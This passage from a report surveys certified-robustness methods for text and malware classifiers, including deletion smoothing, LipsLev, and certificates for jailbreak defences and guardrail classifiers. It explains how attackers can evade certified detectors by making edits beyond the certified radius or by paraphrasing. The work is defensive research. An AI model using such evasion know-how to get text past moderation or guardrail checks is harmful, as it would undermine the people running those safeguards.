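| LipsLev | 38.80% | 13.93% |

The exhaustive search gives the true share of stories that are safe from any single edit. LipsLev certifies 38.80% of the stories, and another 23% are safe but get no certificate. For two edits, the true share lies between the 13.93% that LipsLev certifies and the 46.47% that withstood the attack. On 50 articles from a fake-news collection, one version of the classifier did much better, with 91.33% certified at one edit and 75.33% at two. Longer texts were generally easier to certify.

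LipsLev takes about a hundredth of a second per AG-News story, compared with 29 seconds for trying every edit. But it only works for convolutional networks, an older and simpler design. It doesn't work for transformers, the design behind BERT and modern language models, because there is no general limit on how much they can magnify a change. Their tokenizers are also a problem, because a single typo can change how they split a word.

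### Favouring harmful posts

A platform that wants to stop evasion mainly needs certificates for the posts it flags. RS-Del can change how many votes it takes to flag a post, which can enlarge the certificates for flagged posts but shrink those for harmless ones.

Suppose the baking filter flags a post when a quarter of the shortened copies look like adverts, instead of half. If every copy of an advert looks like one, the advertiser must now bring that share from 100% to below 25%. With a deletion rate of 90%, this takes more than 13 edits, since 0.9¹³ is just above 0.25. For a harmless post, on the other hand, it takes only enough edits to make a quarter of the copies look like adverts:

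| Share of copies needed to flag | Highest radius, flagged posts | Highest radius, unflagged posts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 | 6 |
| 25% | 13 | 2 |
| 5% | 28 | 0 |

Huang and colleagues tested this on malware with a deletion rate of 99.5%, counting edits in bytes. When they lowered the share needed from 50% to 5%, the median radius rose from 137 to 578 bytes for malicious files and fell from 137 to 10 for harmless ones. The detector missed 6.6% of malicious files, compared with 6.8% before. To keep false alarms at 0.5%, they made the underlying classifier less likely to label a shortened copy malicious.

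Lowering the share further brought little benefit. At 1%, the median for malicious files was 582 bytes, well below the theoretical maximum of 918, and at 0.5% it fell to 506.

However, a lower share makes it easier for someone to get another person's post removed or to flood moderators with false alarms. Small innocent edits might also get an honest post flagged.

### Certificates for language-model classifiers

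Smoothing needs only the classifier's decisions, so it can in principle work with a language model of any size. *CluCERT* (2025) applies it to language models by masking random words and replacing them with similar ones. The resulting copies are closer to ordinary text than the fragments left by deleting words.

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) presents a smoothed defence against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a chatbot break its safety rules. Its certificate again depends on the gap between the top two vote shares, which must exceed 1 − 2ρ, where ρ is the share of copies that contain none of the attacker's changes.

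This condition seems too weak. The gap should need to exceed 2 − 2ρ, by the same counting argument as for deleted words. Suppose a text has ten parts, each copy keeps one of them, and the vote is unanimous. If an attacker changes nine parts, ρ is 0.1 and the theorem requires a gap of more than 0.8. The gap is 1, so the theorem would certify the decision even though the attacker controls nine out of ten copies.

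In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) instead try to certify that a whole region of harmful content scores above the threshold of a guardrail classifier, which screens the text going into or out of a chatbot. They trained three such classifiers, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, to detect toxic text. They then ran 10,000 toxic texts through each one, recorded the vectors that reach its last layer and drew boxes around them. The last layer is linear apart from a final increasing function, so they could find the lowest score in each box with a single calculation, as with synonym boxes.

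None of the three classifiers passed, because every set of boxes contained at least one point that the classifier would treat as harmless. But this doesn't show that someone could write a post that gets through, because the worst point in a box may not correspond to any text and can't be converted back into words to check. The boxes also described harmful content poorly for Llama, the largest model, where a single box around its vectors contained only 23% of new toxic texts.

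Kezins and colleagues also modelled the toxic texts as a mixture of bell-shaped clusters, which gives a probabilistic guarantee. At the threshold that best balanced missed texts and false alarms, the certified coverage was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. BERT reached 100% with a much more cautious threshold. These percentages describe the fitted clusters, so a platform can't use them to work out how many edits a particular post can undergo and still be flagged.

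### Outside the radius

An attacker can get around a certificate by making more edits than it covers. In the malware tests, RS-Del classified 91% of files correctly with a guarantee against edits of up to 128 bytes. Two published attacks typically stay within that limit, changing 17 and 58 bytes, but three others change between 17,000 and 2.1 million bytes, far more than RS-Del could certify.

Text has a similar problem. Six words are about 2% of a 270-word article, and a language model that paraphrases the article could easily change half of it. To allow for 135 changed words, deletion smoothing would need a deletion rate of about 99.5%, which leaves one or two words per copy. Huang and colleagues acknowledge in *AdaptDel* that limiting edit distance is only a "syntactic surrogate" for limiting the change in meaning.

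Certificates by smoothing also require a lot of computation. CERT-ED classifies 5,000 shortened copies of each article, which took 4.8 seconds for a LUN article on one powerful graphics processor. Certifying a million such articles would take that processor about 56 days. A platform could avoid most of this computation by taking the vote without calculating a radius, or by certifying only some posts.

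On a live platform, the detector receives only the altered post. A certificate is still useful because it applies to unflagged posts as well as flagged ones. If an unflagged post has a radius of 6, the detector wouldn't have flagged any version of it within six word edits. So if an evader gets a flagged post through with six edits or fewer, the altered post must have a radius smaller than 6. A platform could send unflagged posts with small radii to a reviewer, although some would be posts that nobody altered to evade detection and on which the vote was close.

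A decision can be certified and still be wrong. CERT-ED got 1.72% of unaltered LUN articles wrong, and its certificates apply to those decisions too. If it passes a false story with a certified radius of 6, the story's author can change any six words and it will still get through, as long as the certificate holds.

A large radius can force a detector to make mistakes. In an example from Huang and colleagues, "He likes cat" is one word away from both "He loves cat" and "He hates cat", so a sentiment classifier with a radius of 1 around the first sentence has to give all three the same label. Restricting the certificate to synonyms, as Jia and colleagues did, avoids this. In fact-checking, the claims that *Reign Over Me* came out in 2007 and in 2010 also differ by one word, and only the first is true. A detector with a certified radius of at least one word around either claim must give both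 the same label, so it will be wrong about one of them.
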